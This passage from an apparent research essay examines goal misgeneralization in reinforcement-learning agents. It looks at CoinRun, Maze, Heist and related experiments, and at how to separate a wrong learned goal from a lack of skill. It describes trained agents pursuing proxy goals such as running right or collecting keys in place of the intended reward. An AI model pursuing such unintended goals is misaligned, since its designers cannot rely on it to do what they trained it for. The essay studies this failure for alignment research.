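The same difficulty affects the definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020). An agent has *capability robustness* if it performs well by its own behavioral objective in new situations. It has *objective robustness* if perfectly pursuing that behavioral objective would also satisfy the objective it was trained on. These definitions are useful as rough descriptions, and A lacks the first property while B lacks the second. But Hubinger defined the behavioral objective as what perfect inference would recover from unlimited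 observations of the agent. If the inference assumes that the agent acts optimally, every agent performs perfectly by its own behavioral objective, so none can lack capability robustness. If the inference allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes. A reviewer complained under the post that it was far from clear what perfect inference would be, or what counts as performing "well".

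In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues took the term "objective robustness" from Hubinger and reported what they believed to be the first explicit demonstrations of its failure. In the 2022 version of the paper they switched to "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with *reward misspecification*, where the designers reward the wrong thing by mistake. An agent with a misspecified reward can score high while behaving in a way nobody intended, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores low even though the reward is correct.

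Koch and colleagues also listed three conditions that have to hold before an agent can fail in this way:

- The training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over. Otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences, which fall apart in a new situation.
- Some proxy approximately tracks the reward in training.
- The proxy and the reward come apart in the test.

CoinRun with a large training set meets the first two conditions without modification. The variety that the CoinRun team added to combat overfitting also makes an agent skilled enough to run past a coin and reach the end safely. The conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy, but Koch and colleagues thought this more likely if the proxy is simpler than the true goal, is easier to predict, or gives more frequent feedback.

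### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behavior. Researchers in this field have long known that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of this ambiguity.

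They called one *representational*. In their setting, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the best way to act. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They also included the case where the agent gets the same reward everywhere, because any behavior would then be optimal and no observation could rule it out.

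The other source is *experimental* and concerns real differences in what the agent values. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a small walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarded, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in this grid, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged grid, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that the agent values y and roughly how much compared with x.

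Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design any environment can remove the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals the state's value. Many of these choices fit into one environment, so with $d$ states and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

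Another simulation used a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single grid, even the best method tested misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

CoinRun's ordinary levels leave the same kind of ambiguity about whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. The rewards it collects in training are compatible with both goals, and so is its behavior on held-out test levels. More levels from the same generator would not resolve the ambiguity in training or testing, just as Amin and Singh could not have learned the value of y by watching longer in the original grid. Langosco and colleagues make the same connection, noting that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent does not meet situations that distinguish the two goals until test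 time.

Moving the coin corresponds to moving the walls, but Amin and Singh's proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally, which Agent A does not. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without this assumption. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent of unknown skill.

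They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner stands for all of the agent's competence and all of its quirks, and it turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Agent B might therefore have a reward for reaching the right-hand end and a skillful planner. It might instead have a reward for the coin and a planner that never turns aside to get it. Or it might have a penalty for reaching the end and a planner that minimizes its reward. All three combinations produce the same actions on every level, so no test level can be used to tell them apart.

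Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest combination of reward and planner also fails, because some of the absurd combinations are among the simplest. For example, reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity to a description. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's planning that cannot come from observing its behavior.

Assumptions about an agent's skill are fairly easy to find in CoinRun. If the agent clears a saw and lands on a narrow ledge, we can reasonably assume it could also jump onto a low platform with a coin on it. It may have learned the jump only in front of saws, but researchers can test this by training it a little further.

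### Two definitions and a clumsy coin-seeker

Koch and colleagues' verbal definition from 2021 requires that the agent earn a low reward in the new environment, continue to act capably, and appear to optimize an objective other than the training reward. Agent B fits this definition, but Agent A does not, because it appears to be going for the coin, which is what it was rewarded for in training.

The formal definition in the 2022 version leaves out the requirement of a different objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it as saying that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it acts in a goal-directed manner but doesn't achieve a high reward. Formally, behavior is goal-directed if a goal predicts it better than a fixed reaction to observations does. Agent A could meet both conditions, because it heads for coins but has a low return from dying often. It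 could therefore be labeled a case of goal misgeneralization even though its goal is the right one. The worked example in the 2022 paper doesn't reveal this problem because its only incapable policy memorizes one route and acts randomly elsewhere, rather than pursuing the right goal clumsily.

Shah and colleagues added a condition to prevent such confusions. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

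- The model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

A model is "consistent with a goal" if it already performs the corresponding task well. "Capable" is weaker, and means that someone could tune the model to perform the task well quickly, compared with training a new model from scratch. To test agent B, researchers would train it briefly on levels with moved coins and compare its progress with that of a fresh network. If B soon collects the coins, it was already capable. If B needs about as long as the fresh network, Shah and colleagues would call its low return a capability failure.

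They chose their examples using three related criteria: the model behaves well in training but badly in the test setting without further training, it clearly retains capabilities there, and it achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task.

Agent A meets the first criterion and perhaps the second, but not the third. It gets the coin in 59 percent of episodes and almost never reaches the end without it, so it is not near-optimal at either task. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, A is not a case of goal misgeneralization, regardless of what brief training would show about its capabilities.

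The definitions can also disagree about an agent that runs to the right expertly but has never learned to jump high enough to reach many of the moved coins. Koch and colleagues' description fits this agent as well as it fits B. Whether the agent fits Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how soon it would learn the high jump. Their definition is better at excluding lack of skill, but applying it requires an additional training experiment. They also call their notion of capability provisional and do not say how soon counts as "quickly".

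An example from Shah and colleagues shows that returns can sometimes give more information about why an agent failed than they do in CoinRun. The agent has to visit colored spheres in the correct order, and in training it follows an expert that knows the order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's image upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it past all the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so a strongly negative return suggested that the agent was competently doing something else. CoinRun has no penalties, and an agent that fails there gets 0 whether it has the wrong goal or lacks skill.

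### Can skill and goal be separated at all?

Some critics object to attributing a goal to a network based on its behavior. For any policy, one can write a reward function that gives 1 for every action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, which makes the policy optimal by definition. Hubinger and colleagues made this point about bottle caps, which can be described as perfectly optimizing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

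Koch and colleagues answer this objection with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is useful for predicting what it will do. A reward function that just lists the policy's actions doesn't help us predict anything beyond that list. "Heads for the right-hand end" is far shorter, and it helps us predict what agent B will do on a level nobody has tried. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task for the same reason. Both replies require judgment about what is useful or trivial, but both rule out calling a bottle cap goal-directed.

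A harder objection is that agent B may lack a skill. In training, the coin usually lay next to the end wall, so the network never needed to recognize a coin anywhere else. If it can't pick out a coin on a platform, it would be failing at perception. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to learn that the coin gives the reward when nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. They reply that this is what makes the problem difficult, and that "get to the end of the level" describes the agent's behavior on shifted levels better than "go to the coin".

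The objection is right that B may lack an ability. Evidence about what the network detects would show whether it does. A short period of further training would provide weaker evidence, because the network might learn to recognize coins during it. But even if both failures are called a lack of skill, A and B need different training. A needs practice at reaching coins without dying. B needs levels where the coin and the end are in different places, because more practice on ordinary CoinRun levels could make it a better runner without teaching it anything about coins.

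In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective, since any agent that does badly could count as not really aiming at the reward. Another answered with robots that plan by searching for the movements that maximize a reward written into their program. In unfamiliar surroundings, these robots often do poorly because the search is too weak to find a good plan. This is clearly a capability failure because the robot's goal can be read in its code. A CoinRun network has no goal written in its code, so researchers have to infer its goal from other evidence.

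Some cases fall in between. A newsletter comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* predicted that performance would rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. In a game used by Shah and colleagues, apples earn reward, and shields are useful only while monsters are around. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. It didn't ignore the apples, though, so Shah and colleagues placed its goal in the middle of a spectrum from right to wrong.

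Such cases are a reason not to classify every agent as having either a wrong goal or a lack of skill, but the return alone is still not enough to tell the two causes apart. An agent's return can rise smoothly from 5.9 to 7 because the agent dies less often or because it runs past fewer coins, and the only way to tell which is to count how its episodes end.

The benchmarks' designers never claimed to measure goals, and Koch and colleagues say themselves that Procgen was designed to test whether capabilities generalize. CoinRun's score can still serve that purpose on held-out levels because the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for that end rather than the coin loses no points for pursuing that goal, so this particular proxy goal doesn't explain missed coins on held-out levels. It therefore doesn't undermine the CoinRun team's conclusion that its agents overfit to small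 training sets.

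## Counting how episodes end when the coin is moved

CoinRun doesn't record everything researchers need to sort episodes by outcome. Under Cobbe and colleagues' rules, an episode ends when the character dies, touches the coin or runs out of time, but not when it reaches the right-hand end without the coin. If the coin has been moved, a character that has passed it may jump against the end wall for hundreds of steps until time runs out. Researchers also have to track how far the character got to distinguish this from getting stuck behind the first crate, since both episodes end the same way.

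They can then sort every episode by whether the character gets the coin, reaches the right-hand end without it, or dies or gets stuck before reaching either, as in the example of agents A and B. The coin count is the hardest of the three to interpret, because some coins lie in the character's way. Shah and colleagues, for example, moved the coin by choosing a horizontal position and dropping the coin there until it landed on something solid. A character that runs from left to right will bump into many such coins whether or not the agent is after them. The *base rate* is how often an agent that ignores the coin would get it by accident. Getting the coin is evidence that an agent goes for coins only if it happens more often than the base rate.

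### The moved-coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels in Procgen's hard setting. That is 200 times as many levels as the Procgen team recommends for this setting, so memorizing individual levels would have helped the agents little. The coin was moved only in the test, to a random spot that the character could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

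The agents ran past the coins consistently across several training runs. In 2021 the team also tested a CoinRun network that other researchers had trained and published, and it ran past the coins too, except when it happened to bump into them.

The agents may have looked more indifferent to coins than they were because their network had no memory and received only one image at a time. Once a missed coin had scrolled off the screen, nothing in the network's input indicated that the agent should turn back. But this doesn't explain why the character jumped over the coin in the first place, and Shah and colleagues got the same result using a network with memory.

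### Mixing moved coins into training

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, varying how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. For each agent, they plotted how often the character reached neither the coin nor the end (capability failure) and how often it missed the coin but reached the end (goal misgeneralization).

Goal misgeneralization became less frequent as the share of training levels with a moved coin rose. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels made a large difference. One reader of the 2021 version estimated from the chart that this cut the rate to about a third.

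The effect is surprising because such a mix hardly changes what an agent earns in training. Suppose an agent always runs to the end and misses 40 percent of the moved coins. If 2 percent of its levels have a moved coin, it loses

$$0.02 \times 0.4 \times 10 = 0.08$$

points of average return. Few researchers would notice a training return of 9.92 where 10 was possible. In the individual episodes, however, the difference is between 10 and 0, and PPO learns from individual episodes.

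If moved-coin levels take about as long as others, agents get about 4 million steps of practice on them (2 percent of 200 million), which may be enough to learn a new skill. We therefore can't conclude that the original agents could already recognize and reach coins anywhere and only needed a hint.

The two rates in the chart also come from different levels. Langosco and colleagues measured goal misgeneralization on shifted levels but capability failure on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. Suppose an agent has a capability failure on 5 percent of the training levels and runs past the coin on 35 percent of the shifted ones. We can't infer that it gets the coin on the other 60 percent of the shifted levels, because it may die more or less often there than in training.

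For an agent that ignores coins, performance on the training levels is probably a fair guide to its skill on shifted levels, since it runs through the same kind of terrain in both. An agent that goes after coins may have to make jumps it rarely practiced when the levels are shifted. The measure is therefore least reliable for agents with the right goal, which are also the agents whose low returns on shifted levels would most likely come from a lack of skill.

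The reader who estimated the drop also asked why capability failures became more frequent as more coins were moved. The reader guessed that a few randomly placed coins teach the agent that it has to do something more complicated than run right, before it is competent enough to do it. The reader did not know how to check this.

The rise has at least two other possible explanations. One is that going after coins all over a level is harder to learn than running to the end, and every agent had the same number of training steps. Another is that the rise may come from how the agents were tested. If Langosco and colleagues tested each agent on its own mix of training levels, the agents that trained with more moved coins also faced more of them in the test. Counting all three outcomes on the same shifted levels for every agent would show whether the rise is real. Langosco and colleagues comment only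 on the fall in goal misgeneralization when they discuss the chart.

The paper also calculates a base rate, which is how often an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible. This gives the rate of goal misgeneralization for an agent that ignores coins completely. Even the agent trained only on ordinary levels stayed below that rate. It may have been slightly drawn to coins, or it may have died or got stuck more often on the shifted levels, which would also lower its rate because those episodes don't count as reaching the end. To decide between these explanations, we would need the number of deaths on the shifted levels.

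### The same agent with an invisible coin

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm, V-MPO, and close to 100 million training levels. They trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested them on 1,000 episodes. They report average reward rather than how the episodes ended.

They also tested the agents trained on ordinary levels in a version of the game where the coin was invisible but still worth 10. The average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin. An agent that steers toward coins should get fewer when it can't see them. In the invented example from the previous section, agent A would lose many of its coins and agent B hardly any. The test is convincing because it changes only the coin's visibility, and the base rate comes from the same agent with the same skill.

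Results with an invisible coin can't establish that the agent is competent, though, because an agent that ignored coins and also fell into most pits would earn the same low reward in both versions. Shah and colleagues state that their agent reaches the end of the level while typically ignoring the coin, but they don't report how often this happens. They describe the CoinRun videos on their paper's website as cherry-picked, so the videos can't be used to estimate the frequency either.

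A second set of experiments varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, in both training and testing. Its position was set in steps of 10 percent of the level's length. In one setting the coin was always in the rightmost 20 percent, which presumably means at 80, 90 or 100 percent. Agents trained on these levels also collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

An agent can't score far above the base rate on levels where the coin has been moved unless it has both the skill to reach coins and some tendency to go for them. A high return on these levels is therefore enough to rule out both a wrong goal and a lack of skill.

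The two teams also used very different mixes of levels. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels but put it anywhere, whereas Shah and colleagues moved it in most levels but kept it near the end. Both mixes helped, so the agents apparently don't need to see coins in every part of the level to learn to go for them.

### 59 percent of the coins

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent with Langosco and colleagues' recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. That looks respectable for an agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels, but the rate alone doesn't show that the agent usually goes for the coin and sometimes dies on the way.

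Armstrong and colleagues therefore wrote a crude script that takes no input from the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The script got 55.50 percent of the coins, so a player with no information about the coins did almost as well as the trained agent.

The table includes two further agents that Armstrong and colleagues built to correct the wrong goal. The last column rescales each result so that the script scores 0 and an agent that gets every coin scores 1:

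| Player | Coins obtained | Percentage points above the script | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script that moves right | 55.50% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 0.08 |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 0.22 |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 0.36 |

The rescaled score has a simple interpretation. Let $b$ be the base rate, and suppose an agent goes for the coin and gets it in a share $w$ of episodes, while in the rest it ignores the coin and gets it only by accident. The share of coins it obtains is then

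$$p = w + (1 - w)\,b \quad\text{and so}\quad w = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

For the standard agent, $w$ is 0.0363 divided by 0.445, or about 8 percent.

Even 8 percent may be too high. With 50,000 levels per player, chance alone could account for a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points, so the standard agent did get more coins than the script. But Armstrong and colleagues think its small lead plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They also watched it play, and it kept moving right, past the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was still visible behind it, so forgetting the coin can't explain what it did.

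The script is an imperfect stand-in for a trained agent that ignores coins, because the two differ in skill. A rough model shows how much skill could matter. Suppose the dangers lie evenly along a level and a player survives the whole level with probability $q$. It survives a fraction $x$ of the level with probability $q^x$. If the coin is equally likely to be anywhere, the player gets as far as the coin with probability

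$$\int_0^1 q^x \, dx = \frac{1 - q}{\ln(1/q)}$$

A player that survives half the levels gets as far as 72 percent of the coins, and one that survives 95 percent of the levels gets as far as 97 percent. If the script survived half the levels, then to end up with 55.5 percent of all coins it would have to touch 77 percent of those it got as far as. A runner that survived 95 percent of the levels and touched the same share would get 75 percent of all coins, even if coins were not its goal.

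The standard agent got only 59 percent. Either the script survived far more often than in this example, or the trained agent jumped over more coins than the script. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how often either one died. Measuring the base rate with the same agent and an invisible coin would have avoided the difference in skill.

The percentages also look quite different from those in the chart by Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the chart's authors confirmed that the two teams used different baselines and called the newer scoring method reasonable. The teams also counted different outcomes. Langosco and colleagues plotted how often the character reached the end without the coin, while Armstrong and colleagues counted how often it got the coin. The 40.87 percent of episodes in which the standard agent missed the coin include those in which it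 died or got stuck.

The two better agents use ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). An agent first trains on ordinary levels and stores examples of situations with and without reward. It then moves mostly to the right for the first 50 steps of each of 50 shifted levels, without receiving any reward. From these images, ACE produces two guesses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

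The "prudent" agent pursues the average of the two guesses. For the full ACE agent, a person looks at one typical image for each guess and picks the right guess. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on shifted levels, using that guess as its reward.

Those 100,000 steps are 1/2,000 of the original training, which is close to the brief further training that Shah and colleagues propose as a test of capability. The agent got clearly more coins afterward, so at least some of the standard agent's misses probably did not come from a lack of skill. The evidence would be stronger if Armstrong and colleagues had also trained another agent on these levels for 100,000 extra steps with a reward for reaching the end, to see how much the practice alone helps.

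They describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement, because 16.20 is more than four times 3.63. This ratio depends heavily on the script's score. If the script had got 52 percent of the coins, the ratio would have been less than three. Comparing the two agents directly is more informative. The ACE agent collected 12.57 percentage points more of the coins than the standard agent and still missed 28 percent. They did not count how episodes ended, so we don't know whether the agent died or ran past the coin when it missed.

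ACE is also proprietary. Armstrong and one of his co-authors work at Aligned AI, the company behind it, and the paper describes the algorithm only in outline. Other researchers can rebuild the script and the standard agent, but they can't check the ACE results from the paper alone.

Even a careful count of outcomes can mislead, as two of the replays show. In one level, the standard agent stayed on the left because monsters blocked its route to the right-hand end. In the same level, the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, ending the episode before the monsters affected it. A count would record the standard agent as stuck, and therefore as a capability failure, although its goal was at least part of the reason it got stuck.

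In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Researchers who classify episodes by their first outcome would count the episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent had already reached the end of the level.

### What later studies report

Return is still the main result in later work on correcting the CoinRun agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels and an "expert" agent on levels with moved coins. On the moved-coin levels, the weak agent played until a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold, then the expert chose the next action.

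They ran each method on 1,000 levels and plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. Every method beat the weak agent acting without help. But the plots don't separate episodes in which the character ran past the coin from those in which it died.

The distinction matters because an expert can raise the return either by steering the character to the coin or by keeping the character alive. Trinh and colleagues provide some evidence that help with jumping mattered. To test how well asking for help could work, they trained extra networks on the shifted levels to decide when the expert should take over. One of these networks, which received only the weak agent's internal features, called the expert on 6.1 percent of steps when a coin was present and on 13.4 percent when none was, mostly near ledges. It still beat all the methods that had no training on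 shifted levels.

This network seems to have improved the score without responding to where the coin was. Some of the gain may have come from safer jumps. Many coins lay on ledges, so better landings could also have put the character on coins it would otherwise have jumped over. Counting deaths and missed coins with and without the expert would show how much each contributed.

Trinh and colleagues found in replays that agents that asked for help when unsure of their next action did so most often at the right-hand wall, and rarely when they came across the coin. The characters at the wall had evidently survived the level and missed the coin, as one would expect from a proxy goal. Asking at random moments worked better, perhaps because the expert could step in before the character had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,000 episodes reached the wall without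 the coin, so readers cannot compare the result with that of Langosco and colleagues.

In other games, some researchers use the term goal misgeneralization without separating the outcomes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solves this level but "gets stuck" when the goal or the lava is somewhere else. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck has reached neither the real goal nor the old corner, so sorted by outcome, it would be a capability failure. Training on a single fixed level also lacks the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization.

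Watching replays is less practical in larger studies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training procedures and tests each in more than 250 shifted environments. It aims to predict from the training procedure how an agent will behave in a new environment. At that scale, researchers need a program to record which goal each agent reached.

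One way to automate this is to also write a reward for the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in grid worlds. In one, the true reward is 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy reward is 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time. Researchers can then score the same episode by both rewards. An agent that scores low on both has reached neither target, while one that scores low on the cheese and high on the corner has competently gone to the wrong place.

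## Test levels that separate one goal from another

Counting how episodes end can show that an agent runs past coins, but often doesn't show what goal it is pursuing instead. When the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level, the agent passes it and reaches the end wall. An agent that aims for the wall would do this, but so would an agent that just moves right until the wall blocks it. To tell these two agents apart, researchers need a level on which their goals lead to different places.

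*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a *distinguishing level* in terms of the intended goal and one particular proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns less than the highest possible return for the intended goal. A level with no such policy is non-distinguishing.

By this definition, moving the coin does not always produce a distinguishing level. If the coin lies on the floor of a narrow tunnel, a character heading for the end of the level can't avoid touching it. The words "at least one" matter too. Suppose a mouse can take two equally short routes to the corner of a maze, and only one of them leads past the cheese. A mouse that wants the corner may take that route, so a single success is weak evidence that it wants the cheese.

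### A wall the character can walk through

At least three goals fit what an agent does on ordinary CoinRun levels: getting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated the last two by letting the character pass through the end wall. Each goal predicts the following:

| Goal | Ordinary level | Moved coin | Passable end wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
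| Reach the end wall | Runs to the right-hand end | Passes the coin and runs to the wall | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs to the right-hand end | Passes the coin and runs to the wall | Walks through the wall and keeps going |

The character reached the passable wall in 114 episodes, and each time it walked through and kept going right. If the agent stopped at the wall even 3 percent of the time, a run of 114 episodes without a stop would happen only about once in 30 tries. "Move right" therefore predicts this agent's behavior much better than "reach the wall" does, although the critic gives its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

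The result of this test could also reflect a lack of skill. In training, the episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to stop there or turn around. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall might keep pressing right when it arrives, fall through by accident and be unable to get back. Rewarding the agent briefly for returning to the wall would show how quickly it can learn to do so.

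### Corner or cheese, color or shape

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese at a random spot. Evan Hubinger suggested a version of this game for studying wrong goals, and Langosco's team built it. In their version, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training and at a random spot in the test. An agent whose goal is the cheese should go wherever the cheese is, while an agent whose goal is the corner should still go to the corner.

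The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, which is also good evidence of its skill. The generator builds a new maze for each level, with only one route between any two squares, so a confused mouse would rarely find its way to one particular corner. A mouse that can find the corner will get the cheese by accident only when the cheese lies on its route.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, which they widened in steps from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes with the cheese at a random spot. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the team, since the corner was no longer a reliable place to find cheese. CoinRun agents needed less variety, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments, spreading the coin over the last fifth of the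 level was enough.

The mouse may have learned the goal of going to the top right region and then looking for cheese there. A mouse with this goal would earn the full reward in training but miss most of the cheese placed elsewhere. However, the chart shows only how well the agents performed, and a mouse that wanted the cheese but had little practice in the bottom left of the maze would also do badly. Recording where the unsuccessful mice ended up would distinguish the two explanations.

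A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow either the color or the shape. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102).

With 102 episodes, the true rate probably lies between about 81 and 94 percent, so the agent clearly preferred the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner, and the paper doesn't report how much of the remaining 11 percent this accounts for. An earlier version of the experiment trained an agent with a yellow gem, then tested it with a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. That agent nearly always went for the star. A preference for yellow explains both results, whereas a preference for gems would explain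 only the first.

The color test controls well for skill because reaching either object requires finding a way to a random spot in a maze. A mouse that can reach the gem can also reach the line, so poor navigation cannot explain the preference, though the mouse may not recognize a red line as anything of interest.

Nothing in training indicated whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines, so it is unclear whether the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

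### Keys, shields and trees

In the experiments so far, the proxy and the reward coincided perfectly in training, except in the mazes with a wider cheese region. Agents can also overvalue something that is only a means to the reward. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game to show this, and Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Procgen's Heist. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing.

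The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. An agent whose goal is to open chests should pick up only as many keys as it needs, whereas an agent whose goal is to collect keys should keep collecting them. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the detour delayed the reward.

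Sometimes the agent also went after the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Where it got stuck is strong evidence that it was after keys, even though it failed to distinguish the inventory display from keys it could collect. Researchers who counted only outcomes would miss this evidence and record a capability failure.

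The team describes the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reader suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Under either description, the agent would collect more keys than it needs. The two differ on what it does once the keys are gone, so counting how often it then goes straight to the remaining chests would help to decide between them.

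Shah and colleagues counted both apples and shields in their game Monster Gridworld. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear instead. The intended behavior is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples once the monsters are gone. The rival goal is to collect both all the time.

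The two goals lead to similar behavior while monsters are present. The team therefore trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, and tested all of them for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed every monster before a test episode ended, which created a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior. For each training length, the team did ten training runs, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

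The agents with 25-step training collected more shields and fewer apples than those with 200-step training. The agents with 100-step training behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, the agents with longer training picked up shields at about the same rate as a player that moved at random, so they were apparently taking only the shields that happened to be in their way.

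A low apple count by itself could mean that an agent is bad at finding apples. The high shield count makes this less likely, because it shows that the agent moved around the grid effectively and spent its time collecting shields instead.

In another of their games, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. The world never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts. At first it chopped so poorly that chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both required it to get better at chopping. Once it had the skill, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing.

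To measure what the agent was pursuing at each stage, Shah and colleagues froze its policy and tested it with one to ten trees, each of which grew back immediately. They scaled the results so that random movement scored 0 and greedily pursuing trees scored 1. The policy from the bad period still went for trees when there were only one to three. The final policy scored near 0 with up to six trees and much higher with seven or more. Since this agent chopped well when trees were plentiful, its score near 0 with six trees evidently came from holding back rather than from a lack of skill.

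It is less clear that the early agent had a wrong goal. It had rarely encountered a shortage of trees, so it may not have learned the consequences of cutting them down.

### One agent under two disturbances

Another way to interpret an agent's failure is to disturb the agent in a second way that should damage its skill, then compare the results. Shah and colleagues did this with an agent that visits spheres. It got stuck when its image was upside down, but competently followed a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order.

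The agent moved through a simulated 3D world, 32 meters on each side, with obstacles and five spheres. In training, an expert partner sometimes showed it the order of the spheres and then dropped out at a random moment, so the agent had to remember the rest. The agent never received a reward for following the partner, but it was also trained to predict where the partner was, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner.

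The two possible goals are visiting the spheres that earn reward and following the partner. The agent's inputs included its latest reward, so an agent pursuing reward would follow the "anti-expert" until the first penalty and then try other orders, while an agent whose goal was to follow its partner would carry on. The trained agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, in tests with 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. Shah and colleagues picked the published videos of these runs at random, so the videos should be fairly typical, unlike their cherry-picked CoinRun videos.

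A missing skill could still be part of the explanation. While the expert was present, following it rarely led to a penalty, so the agent may never have learned to react to penalties. But poor exploration alone doesn't explain the size of the loss, since standing still would have earned about 0.

The upside-down image is a useful contrast because both tests use the same network. The agent gets stuck when the image is upside down, so its behavior does not look purposeful under every disturbance. This result does not identify the agent's goal, because an agent with the right goal would presumably get stuck too.

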